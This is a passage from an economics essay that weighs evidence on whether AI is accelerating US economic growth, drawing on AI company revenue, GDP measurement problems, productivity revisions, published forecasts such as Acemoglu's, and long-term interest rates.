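Even so, $18 billion is only about 0.06% of US output, and some of it came from customers abroad. Some of it also went to other firms for chips and computing, so it isn't all value that the two companies added. But their revenue has grown very fast. The post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts growth in 2025 at 200–300% for OpenAI and around 800% for Anthropic, so together they took in roughly four times as much as the year before. At other fast-growing software companies, the growth rate tends to fall by a third to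 a half each time revenue doubles. The table compares revenue that keeps quadrupling every year with revenue whose growth rate falls by a third per doubling.

| Year | Revenue quadruples every year | Growth slows by a third per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| 2026 | $72 billion | $42 billion |
| 2027 | $290 billion | $76 billion |
| 2028 | $1,150 billion | $120 billion |
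| 2030 | $18,400 billion | $230 billion |

Neither column is a forecast. The left-hand column's revenue of $18 trillion in 2030 would be more than half of present US output, and the right-hand column assumes the usual slowdown in growth, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far avoided. Patel's guess of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 is near the right-hand column, while explosive economic growth would require revenue closer to the left-hand one.

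Investment in AI far exceeds revenue from it. Understanding AI expected capital spending by the big technology companies to exceed $500 billion in 2026, about 1.5% of US output. If the equipment lasts five years, that one year of spending adds $100 billion a year in depreciation, more than five times the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic expected in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the big technology companies also use data centres for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services.

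Nobody knows exactly how much of this spending is for AI. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, as a share of GDP, and counts any spending above it as AI spending. This assumes that nothing else would have changed the trend. Soto and colleagues warn that the assumption becomes less safe each year.

### Gains that GDP can miss

AI could be doing more for people than GDP records. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so a product that becomes very cheap soon counts for very little. Suppose translation makes up 1% of spending, AI cuts its price by 90%, and people buy four times as much. Its share of spending then falls to about 0.4%. If the quantity later doubles, that adds about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth, instead of the one point it would have added at the original share.

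This can be correct, since the second doubling may be worth less to people than the first, as the task models with complements imply. Statisticians make mistakes when they miss a fall in price. In many services, they infer output from revenue, as Soto and colleagues point out. If a lawyer with AI charges half as much per contract and drafts twice as many, revenue stays the same, and so does measured output unless the price index captures the lower fee.

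Computer prices fell for decades, but Baker reports that the demand for chips made them rise at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the extra money going into data centres therefore buys the same machines at a higher price.

When employees write software for their firm's own use, no one sells it, so statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. If AI lets two programmers do the work of four, the firm gets the same program, but statisticians record about half as much investment. The saving appears in GDP only if the other two programmers produce something else or the firm's customers get more for their money.

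GDP also leaves out the value people get from AI beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that this value was about $97 billion for American users of generative AI in 2024, based on how much money people would want in return for agreeing to give up generative AI for a month. GDP can even fall when AI makes someone better off. If a woman writes her will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, she has the will and keeps the $500, but the legal industry loses $500 in revenue. Output recovers only when she spends the money on something else and somebody has the time to produce it.

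Uncounted gains of the size estimated for 2024 could hide a small acceleration in growth but not an explosive one. US output is about $33 trillion a year, so for the official growth figure to be one percentage point too low, the uncounted value would have to grow by about $330 billion every year. Even the total uncounted value in 2024 is estimated at less than a third of that. Gains of this size matter most for judging whether AI adds a tenth of a point or half a point to growth.

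### Gains that GDP can exaggerate

Other problems push the figures up. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 onwards but left its estimates of output unchanged (BLS, 2026). Together with a good final quarter, this raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the revision to hours, and later revisions could remove it.

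Estimates of output also change with revision. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5% in August, and BEA raised that to 2.2% a month later. It first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised that to 4.3% in November. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new figures for software prices. If prices turn out to be lower than first estimated, the same spending counts as more software, so measured output rises even though firms bought no more than before the revision.

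Productivity gains from the business cycle can also be mistaken for gains from technology. In the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours grew by 0.1%. Firms often meet a burst of demand by getting more out of existing staff and hire later, so output per hour rises for a while even if work methods haven't improved.

Finally, data centres have a lot of equipment and few employees, so building more of them raises output per hour through investment alone, like the excavator in the trench-digging example. Furman sees some early signs of genuine productivity gains from using AI, but calls them small and debatable. That seems fair, since the figures are consistent with anything from no gain to a few tenths of a point a year.

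### Forecasts and the AI they assume

The best-known low forecast is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used Hulten's rule to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years. He multiplied four numbers. AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of the economy. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these tasks within ten years. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average of the results from the ChatGPT writing experiment and an early version of the customer-support study. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of such tasks. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

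All of these numbers describe AI as it was around 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the two experiments tested chatbots that couldn't carry out a project. Acemoglu's result is now useful as an estimate of what that technology could have done if it had barely improved. The table uses the same formula with different assumptions about AI.

| | Acemoglu's assumptions | Cheaper, better AI for the same tasks | The same AI for half of all tasks |
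|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Share where using it pays | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6% | 16% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

The last column happens to match a March 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points a year, one of many listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it followed the course of electricity and computers. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses US public policy, estimated in 2025 that the boost would peak at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s.

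Cunningham found that most people inside the AI industry expected much more, with total growth between 3% and 30% a year. He attributed the disagreement mainly to how much AI progress people expect, not to their economics. The table supports this for the lower forecasts, because the same formula gives results that differ by a factor of more than twenty. His explanation is weaker at the top of the range. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would make output almost fourteen times as large, and savings on half of all tasks could not achieve that, however large they were. It would take near-complete automation, or feedback from investment and research, and economists disagree about how strong those effects are. Narayanan and Kapoor are also a counterexample, because they can accept rapid AI progress and still expect slow growth.

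AI experts as a group expect less extreme effects than the industry's leaders do. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century", such as electricity. If AI added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, as electric motors did in their best decade, the economy would grow noticeably faster than in the 2010s but far short of a takeoff. This comparison is loose because the experts judged AI's overall importance, and an invention can matter a great deal without adding much to GDP.

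### What long-term interest rates imply

Investors' beliefs are harder to survey but can be inferred from interest rates. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most investors expected explosive growth, lenders would therefore demand a high real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The same would be true if investors expected AI to kill everyone, since they wouldn't live to spend their savings. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience plus expected growth multiplied by a number of around one or more. Expected growth of 30% a year would require real rates above 30%. Actual real rates were far lower, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI soon.

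Baker reports that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds has since risen, by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, and that most analysts attribute most of the increase to spending on AI. A rise of one point cuts the value of a payment due in ten years by almost 10%. If the whole rise reflected investors' fear or hope that money would be nearly worthless by then, because everyone would be either dead or extremely rich, they would be giving this outcome about one chance in ten.

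That is an upper limit on what we can infer from the rise, and probably far too high. Companies borrowing to build data centres push up interest rates even if no one expects growth to change. Baker also mentions a simpler explanation, that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. The argument also has a weakness that Christiano's revenue test lacks, because people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more rather than less, which pushes rates down. Low rates are reasonable evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but investors can be wrong, as they would be on Yudkowsky's view.

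### Four positions and one ordinary record

All four positions are compatible with ordinary growth up to 2026, for different reasons.

| Position | Why growth would still look ordinary in 2026 | What else it leads us to expect by now |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | AI is still a tiny share of output | AI revenue multiplying every year |
| Trend, then break | Narrow systems help with single steps | Little change in factories, housing and medicine |
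| Stored-up jump | Firms haven't put AI to proper use | Capabilities far ahead of use |
| Gradual change throughout | Organisations and rules adapt slowly | Steady adoption and modest gains |

AI revenue is less than a tenth of a per cent of output, so smooth acceleration would still look the same as flat growth, as in the first year of the earlier tripling example. Flat growth therefore doesn't count against smooth acceleration.

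The second column of expectations is only slightly more helpful in distinguishing the four positions. AI revenue has multiplied, as smooth acceleration requires, but the other three positions also allow for a large AI industry. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's position but also with the view that manufacturing gains depend on better robots.

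The record does count against forecasts that growth would have taken off by now. GATE's default run has output growing by 23% in 2027, and the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two main cases starts above 4% a year. One quarter of 4.3% growth doesn't put the US economy on either path, because productivity grew by 2.1% over the past year, as BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also reports.

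How soon output statistics could distinguish smooth acceleration from the other possibilities depends on how fast AI revenue grows. If revenue kept quadrupling each year, the increase in 2027 alone would equal about 0.7% of present US output, and the increase in 2028 about 2.6%. Not all of that would be extra American output, but an effect close to that size would be visible within a year or two. If revenue growth slowed in the usual way, revenue would rise by no more than about $60 billion a year through 2030, or 0.2% of output. In that case, smooth acceleration would either be too slow to measure or not be happening.
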